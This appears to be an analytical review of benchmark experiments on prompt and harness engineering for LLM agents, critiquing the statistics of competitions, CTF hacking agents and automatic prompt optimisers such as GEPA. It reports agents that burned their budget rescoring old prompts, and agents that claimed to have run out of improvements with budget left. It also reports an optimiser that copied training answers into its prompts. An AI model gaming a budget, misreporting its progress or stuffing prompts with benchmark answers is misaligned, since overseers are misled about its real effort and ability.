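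Only two of the 727 logged runs on these three scenarios succeeded, both on the first scenario. Average success rates on the other eight scenarios ranged from 22% to 81%. An entry that scored 72.73%, or eight of the eleven, had therefore very probably solved every scenario that anyone could solve, and the public test was saturated in Anthropic's sense of the word.

Once an entry has solved all eight, a better prompt can raise its score only by solving a work-order scenario. It might still make success on the eight more reliable, but a leaderboard of best scores would not show this. Suppose the template solves each of the eight with a probability of 85%, independently, and a richer prompt does so with 95%. The template then solves all eight in 27% of runs and the richer prompt in 66%, a large difference for anyone relying on the agent. Yet over ten submissions the template has a 96% chance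 of reaching 72.73% at least once, so the two would probably tie on the leaderboard. The organisers published no repeated runs comparing the template with a long prompt, so we don't know whether the longer prompts improved reliability.

None of the prompts submitted to the competition got the model past the work-order scenarios. The organisers attribute this to a real gap in capability rather than a fault in the benchmark, noting that the number of tokens used on these scenarios hardly changed between the public and hidden tests. This is weak evidence, because a badly specified task could also use the same number of tokens each time.

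Results from outside the competition help more. In Patel and colleagues' own experiments, Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the competition model, solved 7 of 36 work-order tasks and 20 of 23 forecasting tasks, so work orders were hard for this kind of model but not impossible. Those experiments used a different harness, in which a supervising agent decides on each step after seeing the result of the last one, whereas the planning track required the whole plan in advance. The choice of harness can affect scores a great deal, since gpt-4.1 completed 65% of the benchmark's tasks in the step-by-step harness and 38% in one that planned ahead.

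Access to the data may be as important as the model. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) loaded the benchmark's files into a graph database, which stores records and the links between them, and had GPT-4 write database queries instead of reading documents through tools. The pass rate on 139 scenarios was 82 to 83%, compared with 65% for GPT-4 in the original set-up. They credit the database, but they also gave the model example queries and one retry after an error, so the prompt and the control code changed along with the data.

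Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also wrote fixed rules that answered the questions without a language model, and these failed on only two of the 139. Those two were the bundling scenario from the competition's public test and its partner from the hidden test. They attribute both failures to how the expected answers group the jobs. The evidence has weaknesses, since they work for the company that makes the database, wrote the rules with the benchmark's questions in view, and used a different scorer. Still, if rules built for the purpose could not match those two expected answers, the bundling scenarios may be faulty or at least underspecified. The other work-order scenarios look like ordinary retrieval and counting, which is easy for a database but which a 70-billion-parameter model does badly when reading long records.

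The scores most plausibly plateaued because this model, with these tools, could not solve three work-order scenarios, one of which may have been close to unanswerable. The best public score among the documented entries in the execution track was also 72.73%, which fits this explanation. A planning prompt could tell the model when to call the work-order agent but had little influence over how that agent searched its records. The plateau does not show that prompts in general, or the model, had reached their limit.

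One change to the harness supports that last point. Patel and colleagues found that in about 10% of failures in the full benchmark, an agent should have asked for clarification but did not. When they let the specialised agents put questions to the supervising agent, the completion rate rose from 59% to 66% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 44% to 61% for Llama-3-405B. Both models had been capable of more than their first scores suggested. But because the researchers diagnosed the failures and measured the gain on the same benchmark, part of the gain may not carry over to other tasks.

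### What happened on the hidden scenarios

Mean planning scores fell by 11.3 points from the public to the hidden scenarios. One reason to expect a fall, described in the previous section, is that teams entered their best submission. Among ten equally good prompts whose errors have a correlation of 0.75, the highest-scoring one would lead by about 10 points on a test of this size.

Another possible explanation is the scenarios themselves. All 35 logged runs failed the three hidden work-order scenarios and a fourth hidden scenario, which asked what types of time-series analysis the system supports. Its public counterpart, a similar question about forecasting models, had a success rate of 79%. On the hidden question, the judge gave all 35 runs zero for every quality it rated, including clarity, and recorded no invented content. The organisers infer that the system declined to answer. A fault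 in the scenario or its grading would produce the same pattern, and seems at least as likely because entries with such different code all had the same result.

Whatever the cause, only seven of the 11 hidden scenarios were solvable in practice, which matches the best hidden score of any documented entry, 63.64%. The entry with the longest prompt fell from 72.73% to 63.64%, so it solved all seven. For an entry that reliably answered the public forecasting question, the broken hidden counterpart alone lowers the score by 9.1 points, most of the average fall. Other pairs also differed in difficulty, and in some the hidden question was easier, so the data cannot cleanly separate the effect of harder questions from that of lucky selection.

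The organisers suggest, based on the gaps, that worked examples carried over best and that review loops and rules against invented content overfitted to the public scenarios. But the entry represented by the template also fell by 18.2 points, exactly as much as the one with a review loop, and a template that nobody had tuned cannot have overfitted through its wording. Another entry with worked examples fell by the same amount. Hidden scores among the leading planning entries ranged from 45.45% to 63.64%, a difference of only two scenarios. If one entry solves the same five scenarios as another, plus two more, an exact test on the two where they differ gives a p-value of 0.5, which is no evidence of a difference.

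Elsewhere the organisers argue that the system did not overfit, because the average run completed 47% of the hidden scenarios and 43% of the public ones. But these averages come from different sets of runs. The public average covers about 244 runs, including early and failed attempts, while the hidden average covers 35 runs of entries that teams had selected.

The correlations between public and hidden scores use more entries. For planning, the correlation was 0.69 over 20 entries, so a good public score was a moderately good sign of a good hidden one. (A second calculation gives 0.62, with a p-value that fits the 11 ranked teams.) For execution, it was −0.13 over 13 entries, with a p-value of 0.71. A proposal to rank agents by predictive validity, meaning how well a score forecasts results on other tasks, draws on the execution figure. With only 13 entries, though, the 95% confidence interval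 runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. Public execution scores may not have predicted hidden ones at all, or they may have predicted them fairly well but a test of 11 scenarios was too noisy to show it.

The final ranking still favored high public scores. The published totals fit a formula that gives 60% weight to the public score, 30% to the hidden score and 10% to t-match, a measure of textual similarity. Because t-match ran from 0 to 1 and the other scores from 0 to 100, it added at most 0.05 points per track. The winning team scored 45.45% on the hidden scenarios in both tracks. The runner-up scored 54.55% in both, and the fourth-place team scored 54.55% and 63.64%. If t-match had been on the same scale as the other scores, the top two teams would have swapped places.

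### Guardrails in the execution track

The better execution entries mostly added checks around the existing agents instead of organising them in new ways. One scored several candidate responses by simple rules, sometimes had a language model clean up the chosen one, and solved seven scenarios in both tests. Another ranked outputs by keywords and removed text left over from earlier steps. It solved seven scenarios in the first test and six in the second. A third ran agents in parallel, retried failures and took the answer they agreed on.

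One entry sent each question to a main agent, then to a fallback agent if the first answer failed a light check. It solved five public scenarios and seven hidden ones. The organisers think the fallback helped on the hidden questions, which were more varied. They could be right, but a difference of two scenarios is about what chance would produce between two tests of this size.

Such changes make sense given how the agents failed. The most common label in the organisers' failure records was a missing final answer, followed by poor error handling. For several teams, more than 30% of execution submissions did not run to completion. In the largest group of execution entries, the code caught a common type of program error and continued with partial results, where the original code would have stopped.

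There is less evidence for these descriptions than for planning. For most of the leading execution entries, the organisers relied on summaries rather than the code, and the archive for the winning team's entry was incomplete. Nobody removed one guardrail at a time to see which mattered.

### Variation in cost and sensitivity to prompts

The organisers also claim that some parts of the benchmark measure sensitivity to prompts more than capability. They describe the forecasting scenarios as cheap and easy to game, and the work-order scenarios as expensive but fair. If this is true, a benchmark designer could give less weight to the parts that reward wording.

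Their measure is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the tokens sent in a run. It was 1.68 for forecasting and 0.76 for work orders. This measures how much token use varied, not how often the agent succeeded. An agent can use 20,000 tokens in one run and 100,000 in the next and give the correct answer both times, and the two public forecasting scenarios had steady success rates of 79% and 81%. Dividing by the mean also makes tasks that use few tokens look erratic. The standard deviation was about three times as large for work orders as for forecasting, at about 185,000 tokens against 59,000.

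The work-order scores were stable only because nearly every run scored zero. Scores this uniform cannot separate a capable agent from a weak one, so giving these scenarios more weight would not have made the ranking more informative. To measure sensitivity to prompts, the organisers would have had to run several prompts repeatedly on the same scenarios, with the rest of the harness fixed, and compare how much success varied between prompts with how much it varied between repeats of the same prompt.

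## Experiments with hand-written prompts and agent settings

Several research groups have held the model fixed, changed the prompt or a setting by hand, and run the same tasks again, a comparison that the competition lacked. The effects range from nothing detectable to a tenfold rise. One possible explanation is that a change helps most when the starting harness lacked something the model needed, such as room to reason, a tool or a fact about the task.

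### Letting the model reason before it acts

The tenfold rise comes from *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026), a set of 37 small grid games in which an agent must, for example, find keys to open doors or push boxes onto targets. Berseth ran the same models in two preset harnesses. In one, the model sees the current grid and must reply with a single number representing an action. The other harness shows the same grid but asks for a short chain of reasoning before the number. Neither keeps a memory of earlier steps.

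The score measures where an agent's total reward falls between random play and a purpose-built reference program:

score = (agent − random) / (reference − random).

Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.023 without reasoning and 0.228 with it. Across several Qwen models and two ways of describing the grid, reasoning multiplied scores by 3 to 10. These ratios are large partly because the scores without reasoning were barely above random play. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B closed about a fifth of the gap to the reference program.

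Berseth then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 250,000 moves by the reference programs, with no reasoning in the examples. The trained model scored 0.447 without reasoning and 0.444 with it, so the gap shrank from 0.205 to 0.003. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because the games and the two presets stayed the same and only the model's dependence on written reasoning changed.

The reasoning setting also has a large effect on scores in more realistic tasks. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at its three reasoning settings. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, it solved 3.2% of tasks at the low setting, 28.8% at medium and 40.5% at high. On the first version of Terminal-Bench, the figures were 18.8%, 27.5% and 44.5%.

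### A harness that made a model look weak

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 high-school-level hacking exercises in which an agent searches a system for a hidden string called a flag. By late 2024, published scores included 29%, 40% and 72%, the last with specially designed interactive tools. In the Palisade Research report *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues then reached 95% with fairly ordinary methods.

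Their baseline, taken from the benchmark's own harness, limited the agent to 10 actions and showed it at most five earlier steps and only 500 characters of each command's output. GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten.

Turtayev and colleagues gave the agent its full history, up to 3,500 characters of output, 30 actions, a set of preinstalled hacking tools and a structured format for commands. They also prompted it to reason before each action and had a stronger model, o1-preview, write a plan partway through. With five attempts per task, this agent solved 81 of 85 tasks. The baseline had solved only 43 with ten attempts per task, so repeated attempts were not the main cause of the improvement.

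They also reversed the changes one at a time. The agent solved 8 fewer tasks without the structured format and 4 fewer when limited to 10 actions. It solved 3 fewer without the extra tools, 3 fewer without the plan, and 2 fewer when GPT-4o wrote the plan instead of o1-preview. No single restriction explains the low baseline, and most of the changes were to the harness rather than the wording of the prompt.

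The 95% is not directly comparable with the earlier figures. Turtayev and colleagues excluded 15 tasks, most of which depended on unavailable internet resources, and the 29% came from a different model, Gemini 1.0. If the excluded tasks counted as failures, the score would be 81%. The team also used the same tasks for tuning and for reporting results. To check whether the model had seen the answers in training, they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of those tasks seemed easy, but the check did not establish whether the model had seen the answers.

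### LangChain's changes on Terminal-Bench 2.0

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% while keeping the model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed. According to Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, the most common failure was that the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided that it looked fine and stopped. The company made these changes:

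- The system prompt tells the agent to plan, build, test the result against the original task, and fix what fails.
- When the agent tries to finish, the harness stops it and reminds it to check its work.
- At the start of a run, the harness lists the nearby directories and looks for installed tools such as Python.
- The prompt explains that automatic tests will grade the work, so the agent should follow file paths in the task exactly.
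- The harness warns the agent about the time remaining.
- After many edits to the same file, the harness suggests reconsidering the approach.
- The model uses its highest reasoning setting for planning and final checks, and the next one down in between.

Several of these give the agent facts it did not have, namely the directory layout, the time limit and the grading method. Others correct a bad habit, which fits the hypothesis less well because the agent could already have tested its work without being told to.

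Trivedy gives separate scores only for the reasoning settings. Agents using the highest setting throughout scored 53.9% because they ran out of time. With the next setting down, they scored 63.6%, almost 10 points more, and with the mixture of settings they scored 66.5%. More reasoning had raised scores for gpt-oss-120b, but it can also lower them under a strict time limit.

The company tuned its harness on the same 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks it used to report results. It decided what to change by studying records of failed runs, and the post mentions no held-out tasks. The gain of 13.7 points is about 12 tasks, or nearly two standard errors if each task had one attempt, so it probably isn't just luck. How much of the gain would transfer to other tasks is unknown. Telling an agent to test its work should help almost anywhere, but Trivedy notes that real coding work usually has no strict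 time limit, so the time warnings may help less outside the benchmark. The company had not done the same tuning for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 59.6% with an earlier version of the harness.

### Telling the agent that a high score is possible

Telling an agent what scores are possible can also raise its results. In experiments from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a prompt for writing poems so that the poems would score higher with a hidden judge. It could request the judge's scores on sample poems, up to a fixed budget. The researchers told the agent that near-perfect scores, around 9, were possible and that a score around 4 was far from the best. They also added general advice on searching and changed the harness so that after each submission a fresh agent took over with the previous agent's notes. Together these changes roughly doubled the final score at every budget. When GPT-5.5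 did the same task with a budget of 1,000 scores, adding only the statement about what was possible raised its result from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalised scale.

The prompted agents did not use more of the judge's scores, but spent more tokens thinking about each one. Attempts to make agents work harder went badly. When some agents learned that final grading would begin only after they had spent 95% of their budget, they used up what they had left by rescoring old prompts. Of 15 agents that received repeated instructions from the harness to work harder, 13 said they had run out of improvements, with on average more than half their budget unspent.

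This fits the hypothesis, since the agents lacked a reason to keep looking. But the researchers could write that sentence only because they knew the task was learnable. A developer facing a new problem often does not know whether it is learnable, so part of the gain comes from information about the benchmark.

### Instructions that add little

Engländer and colleagues also tested an instruction to explore the environment before starting work. It raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 1.4 points on Terminal-Bench, 1.9 on AppWorld and 4.4 on SWE-bench Verified, an average of 2.57. The gains were probably small because an agent with a command line can already list files and usually does.

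A stricter version, which required the agent to examine every file it found, scored 44.5% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 40.0% for the prompt without exploration advice. This version was the best of four variants tried on the same 80 tasks. With ten attempts per task, the run-to-run standard error of a difference between two prompts is at most about 2.5 points. The 1.4-point gain could easily be noise, and the 4.5-point gain is suggestive.

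An agent may not use information that its harness makes available outside the prompt. When Engländer and colleagues put a file with the complete solution in the working directory, the agent came across it in 81% of Terminal-Bench runs but opened or ran it in only 37%. The score rose from 44.5% to 55.9% with the file, and was 76.3% when they put the solution's text in the prompt instead.

Many developers keep a file of guidance about their code repository, often called AGENTS.md, which the harness adds to the prompt. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports tests of four coding agents with such files. Files written by language models slightly lowered the success rate and files written by developers slightly raised it, but neither effect was statistically significant, and both kinds made runs longer and more expensive. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also reports no detectable benefit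 on three Python repositories, although its sample could rule out only gains above 10 to 15 points.

The agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* generally followed the instructions in their context files, testing more and exploring more widely. The problem is more likely that the files added little to what the agents could read in the code, and the paper recommends including only what the codebase does not already contain.

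### Taking something away from a working agent

If the hypothesis is right, removing something the model needs should lower its score. Engländer and colleagues found that in a harness called SWE-agent, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified with a file-editing tool and 5.8% with only the command line. But in Terminus, a simpler harness, the same model scored 45.9% with only the command line. Training also made a difference, since a model fine-tuned on command-line runs fell only from 34.2% to 23.2% in SWE-agent without the editing tool.

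A larger set of experiments found much smaller effects. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports almost 10,000 runs of coding agents built on Gemma 4, Google's family of open-weight models, for a Kaggle competition. The tasks come from public Python repositories and resemble those in SWE-bench Verified. The competition returns only one noisy score a day on 58 tasks, so Nguyen needed a local test system to compare agents. AI agents wrote the code, the agent variants and the analyses, and a human approved machine use and releases.

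One experiment tested four technical changes to the prompts of a working agent based on E4B, a small Gemma model, making one change at a time. It used 231 tasks with four attempts at each. One change deleted the model's earlier reasoning from every later prompt, another switched off the automatic summaries of long histories, and the other two altered the formatting. None had a detectable effect on the score. Deleting the reasoning had the largest estimated effect, −2.1 points, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to +0.4.

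Deleting the reasoning did slow the agent, however. It generated almost twice as many tokens, its average run lengthened from 78 to 137 seconds, and 11.5% of runs ended unsolved at the time limit, compared with 1.8% before. The model may have redone the reasoning that the harness had deleted, which would explain why the main effect was extra time.

Nguyen also blocked agents based on a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, from running the repositories' tests. On 30 tasks, one agent solved 19 with the tests blocked and 17 with them allowed, and another solved 17 both ways. These were single runs from different sessions, so only a large drop would have been noticeable. Even so, given LangChain's emphasis on testing, one would expect some drop.

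These results suggest a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which a missing item limits the score when the model cannot find it, rebuild it or work around it. A model that must answer with one number has nowhere else to write its reasoning, and an agent stopped after ten actions cannot take more. But an agent whose earlier reasoning disappears can redo it if there is time.

The narrower version is still easier to apply after an experiment than before it. Nguyen had expected the prompt details to matter. Comparisons between studies are also weak evidence, because the models, tasks and starting scores all differ, and an agent that starts near zero has more room to improve.

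### Six configurations of the larger Gemma agent

Nguyen began with the 31B model and compared six configurations on 70 tasks, with one run per task. The configurations ranged from a publicly available single agent to designs in which one agent hands the task to a second agent that writes the code. The totals were between 37 and 44.

An early two-agent design solved 20 of the first 30 tasks, while the public agent solved 17. On the next 40 tasks, a revised version solved 19 and the public agent solved 20.

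The configuration that solved 44 tasks did better than the public agent on 10 tasks and worse on 3. An exact test gives p = 0.09, before any correction for the five comparisons with the public agent. This configuration was also the last of several versions that the team developed while looking at results on these tasks, so its total is the most likely to be inflated by the selection effect. Of the tasks, 25 were solved by all six configurations and 20 by none. Results differed on the remaining 25, but each configuration was run only once, so those differences can't show whether one configuration was better or just lucky.

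### Screening and confirming changes to the smaller agent

For the E4B agent, Nguyen separated the choice of a variant from the test of that variant:

1. Build several variants of the baseline agent.
2. Screen them: run every variant and the baseline twice on the same 48 tasks, and pick the variant that solves the most runs.
3. Fix the candidate, the new tasks, the pass rule and the analysis before running the test.
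4. Confirm: run the candidate and the baseline four times on each new task, and apply the rule once.

To pass, a candidate had to gain at least 3.45 points, equivalent to two of the competition's 58 tasks, with a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025. At least three repositories had to show a gain, and the overall gain had to stay positive when any one repository was left out. The rule also limited extra running time and errors.

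The team followed this procedure three times. The first candidate had a changed prompt, the second had a new way of editing files, and the third used an extra agent for one step of the work.

| Change | Solved in screen, baseline and candidate (of 96 runs) | Lead in screen | Solved on new tasks, baseline and candidate | Gain on new tasks | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 19 and 25 | +6.2 points | 63 and 62 of 288 runs | −0.35 points | 0.60 |
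| File editing | 21 and 22 | +1.0 points | 103 and 101 of 512 runs | −0.39 points | 0.60 |
| Additional agent | 20 and 25 | +5.2 points | 97 and 118 of 512 runs | +4.10 points | 0.0405 |

None of the candidates passed. The screens had not been strong evidence for them. Nguyen estimated that if no variant differed from the baseline, the best of five would still lead it by 2.4 points on average, and the best of two by 1.2. In that case, leads as large as those of the prompt and the additional agent would appear about one time in ten.

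All five variants beat the baseline in the first screen, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a low baseline score makes every variant look better. The baseline solved 19 runs in that session, compared with 21 and 20 in the other two.

The third candidate came close to passing. Its lead of 21 solved runs is 2.9 times the standard deviation of run-to-run noise, so the two agents very probably differ on those 128 tasks. But the pass rule tests whether the gain would also appear in other repositories. Tasks from the same repository tend to succeed and fail together, so the test uses the 19 repositories as its units rather than the 512 runs. Nine repositories improved and six got worse, and three repositories with 27 of the tasks supplied most of the net gain. The resulting p-value was 0.0405, above the limit of 0.025.

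### Tasks that no run solved

Most of the tasks could not show an improvement, at least not in a few runs. The baseline ran eight times on each of the 128 tasks used for the second and third candidates. It solved 10 tasks every time, 35 some of the time, and 83 never. A change that affects only those 35 must raise their average success rate by 15 points to raise the overall rate by 4. The work-order scenarios in the AssetOpsBench competition shrank differences between prompts in the same way.

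"Never" here means only that a task wasn't solved in a limited number of runs. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. The second and third candidates solved seven of the 83 tasks, but in only 10 of 664 runs, about what one would expect if some tasks had a small chance of success all along. After 16 runs per task by the baseline and the two candidates combined, 76 tasks were still unsolved.

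More time would hardly have helped the small model, since only 0.4% of its failed runs on the local system ran out of time. In 93% of them, the agent submitted a repair that the tests rejected. Changing the model made more difference than any of the prompts. On 26 tasks that both models attempted, agents with the 31B model succeeded in 38.5% of runs and the E4B baseline in 12.8%, though the two ran on different machines. The larger model solved 11 of the tasks at least once, including all 5 that the smaller one solved.

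### Why "not confirmed" does not mean "no effect"

Before the third confirmation, Nguyen estimated that a candidate with a true gain of 3.45 points would pass only about half the time. This is mostly because 3.45 points is also the minimum measured gain needed to pass, and chance will put such a candidate's measured gain below that in about half of all tests.

Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of a true gain of this size and otherwise has no effect. If it would pass the test 50% of the time with a true gain and 2.5% of the time with no effect, then a failed test lowers the chance that the gain is real from 50% to about 34%, which is useful evidence against the gain but far from enough to rule it out.

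Larger gains are easier to confirm if they are spread across many tasks. In simulations of a 5.2-point gain spread evenly over the tasks, the candidate passed about 60% of the time with 72 tasks and 90% with 200. When the gain was confined to four repositories, it passed only 16% of the time with 72 tasks and 25% with 200. A prompt that helps greatly with one kind of code would therefore usually fail the test.

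The three failures also differ as evidence. The first two candidates did slightly worse than the baseline, which is some evidence against a large gain but does not rule out a small one. For the second candidate, run-to-run noise alone leaves room for a true gain of about 2.4 points on the same tasks. The third candidate's measured gain of 4.10 points favours a real improvement. On a rough normal approximation, that result is about six times as likely if the true gain is 3.45 points as if it is zero. It still fell short of the standard set beforehand, and Nguyen does not call the change an improvement.

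Repeating the test on the same tasks would not settle the question, because the team had already used them for two confirmations and had built the third candidate after seeing the results of the first. There is also no obvious supply of new tasks, since the experiments had used 479 of the 579 suitable ones, and 68 of the remaining 100 come from a single repository.

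## Experiments with automatic prompt optimisers

An automatic prompt optimiser uses a second language model to read failed runs and edit the prompt. This model can read far more failures than a person would have time for.

### How GEPA works

Most of the experiments below use GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, ran it on an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. The agent has two prompts, one for an orchestrator that plans and assembles the report and one for a researcher that searches. With 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks, each round went like this:

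1. Pick a candidate (a pair of prompts) from those kept so far.
2. Run the agent with it on three training tasks.
3. Show a language model, the reflector, the full record of those runs, with written feedback from the grader.
4. Have the reflector diagnose the failures and rewrite one of the two prompts.
5. Run the new candidate on the same three tasks and drop it if it does no better.
6. Otherwise, score it on all 24 validation tasks and add it to the pool.

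A complete round costs 30 runs, so the budget of 240 runs produced only six rewrites with a validation score.

The "Pareto" part of the name refers to how GEPA decides which candidates to build on. If s_k(i) is candidate k's score on validation task i, GEPA considers k only if, for at least one task,

s_k(i) = max_j s_j(i).

GEPA also drops any candidate that another one matches or beats on every task, so a candidate with a poor average can survive if it does best on one unusual task. It builds more often on candidates that lead on many tasks, and finally returns the one with the best average.

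| Candidate | Built from | Prompt rewritten | Words in both prompts | Share copied from training questions | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | none | 1,069 | 0% | 0.672 |
| 1 | 0 | researcher | 1,754 | 24% | 0.725 |
| 2 | 1 | orchestrator | 2,535 | 40% | 0.795 |
| 3 | 2 | researcher | 3,068 | 40% | 0.867 |
| 4 | 2 | orchestrator | 3,611 | 48% | 0.874 |
| 5 | 4 | researcher | 4,039 | 59% | 0.805 |
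| 6 | 4 | orchestrator | 4,336 | 50% | 0.840 |

GEPA built the winner, candidate 4, from candidate 2, even though candidate 3 had a much higher average by then. A search that always continued from the current leader would not have built on candidate 2.

ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) keeps a playbook of strategies for the agent to read, and adds to and edits it as the agent gains experience, rather than rewriting the prompt from scratch. This is meant to prevent the loss of detail that occurs when a model repeatedly condenses the same prompt.

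Meta-Harness changes the harness, which is the program around the model. According to *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), a coding agent receives the earlier harnesses with their results and writes the code for a new one. After a fixed number of rounds, Meta-Harness returns the harness with the highest recorded score.

### A test on topics the optimiser never saw

Lumer and colleagues grouped their tasks by source article and put each group entirely into training, validation or test. The test set had 500 tasks on 254 topics, none of which appeared in the other two sets, so an answer copied from a training task could not help there. Each report received a score between 0 and 1:

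R = A · (0.25 L + 0.30 V + 0.30 F + 0.15 N).

A is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. L is the share of citations whose link exists in the collection, V is the share whose page is relevant to the claim, and F is the share whose page supports the specific claim. N measures whether the citations have correct numbers. Language models judged V, F and the doubtful cases of A.

On the validation tasks, the winning prompts raised the score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test tasks, they raised it from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). Reporting the validation result would have overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6. Two more searches with different random seeds produced test gains of 0.130 and 0.112, so the mean test gain over the three searches was 0.107.

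The agent improved mainly at citing sources. On 200 of the test tasks, its scores for working links, relevance and factual support each rose by about 0.09, while the share of correct answers rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%. GEPA had added rules to the prompt such as putting the answer first, attaching one claim to each citation, and checking that the cited page supports the claim.

This is good evidence that an automatic optimiser can find improvements that transfer to new topics. It does not show transfer to other kinds of work, since the test used the same news collection, the same type of question and the same grader. The gain was also uneven, with 287 tasks improving and 147 getting worse.

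### Copied answers that earned nothing

Nearly half of the text in the winning prompts was a list of training questions with their answers and source addresses, which the reflector had put under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts". To test whether this text helped, Lumer and colleagues ran the starting and winning prompts on the 24 training questions. The winning prompts scored 0.090 higher than the starting prompts, hardly more than their gain on topics the prompts had never covered.

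They then wrote 96 new questions about the training topics. The gain was 0.071 on topics whose answers were in the prompt and 0.154 on the others. Some of the answers copied into the prompt didn't match the correct ones in the dataset.

One likely reason is that the agent already answered 22 of the 24 training questions correctly with the starting prompts, so a perfect answer key could have corrected only the other two. The rest of a correct report's score depends on citations. Copied answers might raise the score much more on a benchmark that grades only the answer and that the agent mostly fails. The test was also small, with one run per question.

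### Why the validation gain was too large

The gain was 0.123 higher on validation than on test. Lumer and colleagues attribute this excess to the selection effect described earlier, because the best of several prompts was picked on 24 tasks with a noisy judge. They reject copied text as the cause, although its share and the validation score rose together across the seven candidates, with a correlation of 0.83. If copied answers had produced the excess, they argue, it should have appeared in full on the questions the reflector had copied, but the gain there was only 0.090. The excess also varied from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three searches, whereas one would expect memorisation to have a stable effect.

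The task split supports them even more directly. The reflector read only training runs, and the training and validation sets had no topics in common, so an answer copied from a training question would not have matched any validation question.

The size of the excess is also plausible. Judging by the test results, a prompt's measured gain on 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065, so the excess is a little under two standard errors. Choosing the best of six equally good rewrites would typically account for about half the excess. Another 0.030 came from the starting prompts, which scored lower on validation than on test and so made every rewrite look better. The drops of 0.069 and 0.034 for candidates 5 and 6 could easily be noise, though Lumer and colleagues suggest that those prompts scored worse because they had grown too long.

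The small number of tasks and the agent's variation from run to run seem more likely causes of the gap between validation and test gains than noise in the judge's scores. In a variant of the experiment, Lumer and colleagues scored each report three times and averaged the results, which should have reduced the judge's noise. The validation gain still exceeded the test gain by 0.049, compared with 0.043 for single scoring. However, two searches per variant are too few to settle the cause.

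### How much the search contributed

To see how much of the gain came from general rules, Lumer and colleagues removed the answer key and two citation examples that contained answers from the winning prompts. On 100 test tasks, the starting prompts scored 0.684, the trimmed prompts 0.731 and the full prompts 0.767. The trimmed prompts kept about 57% of the gain.

The paper calls its recipe hand-written and concludes that a practitioner could get most of the improvement by writing down the rules, but the recipe was made by deleting text from GEPA's prompts. The experiment shows that the useful part of those prompts is readable and general, and leaves open whether anyone would have written it without the search. The recipe's gain is also uncertain, at 0.047 with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.106. The remaining 0.036 of GEPA's gain is no more certain, so the deleted text may have helped too.

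The search used roughly 40 million tokens. In a check on six questions, the winning prompts made the agent use about 32% more tokens per question, mostly because it retrieved and read more material. Part of the gain may therefore come from the agent doing more work on each question.

### Three optimisers on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, compared GEPA and Meta-Harness with RELAI-VCL, a method from their own company, RELAI. RELAI-VCL may change prompts, tools and code, but rejects any candidate that breaks a task the agent could already solve.

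All three methods started from the same GPT-5.5 agent. Each had 200 runs to improve it on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi then tested the resulting agents on those 12 tasks plus 10 other hard tasks that had a longer time limit. Finally, each method had another 200 runs to improve its agent on all 22 tasks.

They ran each task twice in every test, so each percentage corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 24 or 44 runs. Subtracting the successes out of 24 from the successes out of 44 gives the results on the ten new tasks.

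| Agent | 12 tuned tasks (24 runs) | 10 new tasks (20 runs) | All 22 tasks (44 runs) | All 22 after second round (44 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 (62.5%) | 10 | 25 (56.8%) | 25 (56.8%) |
| GEPA | 17 (70.8%) | 7 | 24 (54.5%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Meta-Harness | 16 (66.6%) | 14 | 30 (68.2%) | 26 (59.1%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 (79.2%) | 13 | 32 (72.7%) | 34 (77.3%) |

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi conclude that GEPA overfitted, because its agent beat the baseline on the tasks used for tuning but fell below it on the enlarged set. That deficit is one run out of 44. On the new tasks alone, GEPA's agent succeeded in three fewer runs than the baseline, a difference of about one standard error.

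The text of GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting. It grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and included lessons for three named tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. After the second round it had 195 lines and covered five named tasks. The deep-research prompts also picked up task-specific material, so this seems to be a common result of letting a reflector read full run records. However, there is no clear evidence in either experiment that this material lowered the score on new tasks.

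By the paper's own figures, both RELAI-VCL and Meta-Harness transferred positively to unseen tasks, although one summary in the paper says only RELAI-VCL did. Meta-Harness reached 68.2% on the enlarged set, 11.4 points above the baseline, and solved one more run than RELAI-VCL on the ten new tasks. Elsewhere the paper makes the narrower claim that only RELAI-VCL both transferred and kept improving in the second round. The figures fit that claim, but the further improvement was only two runs out of 44.

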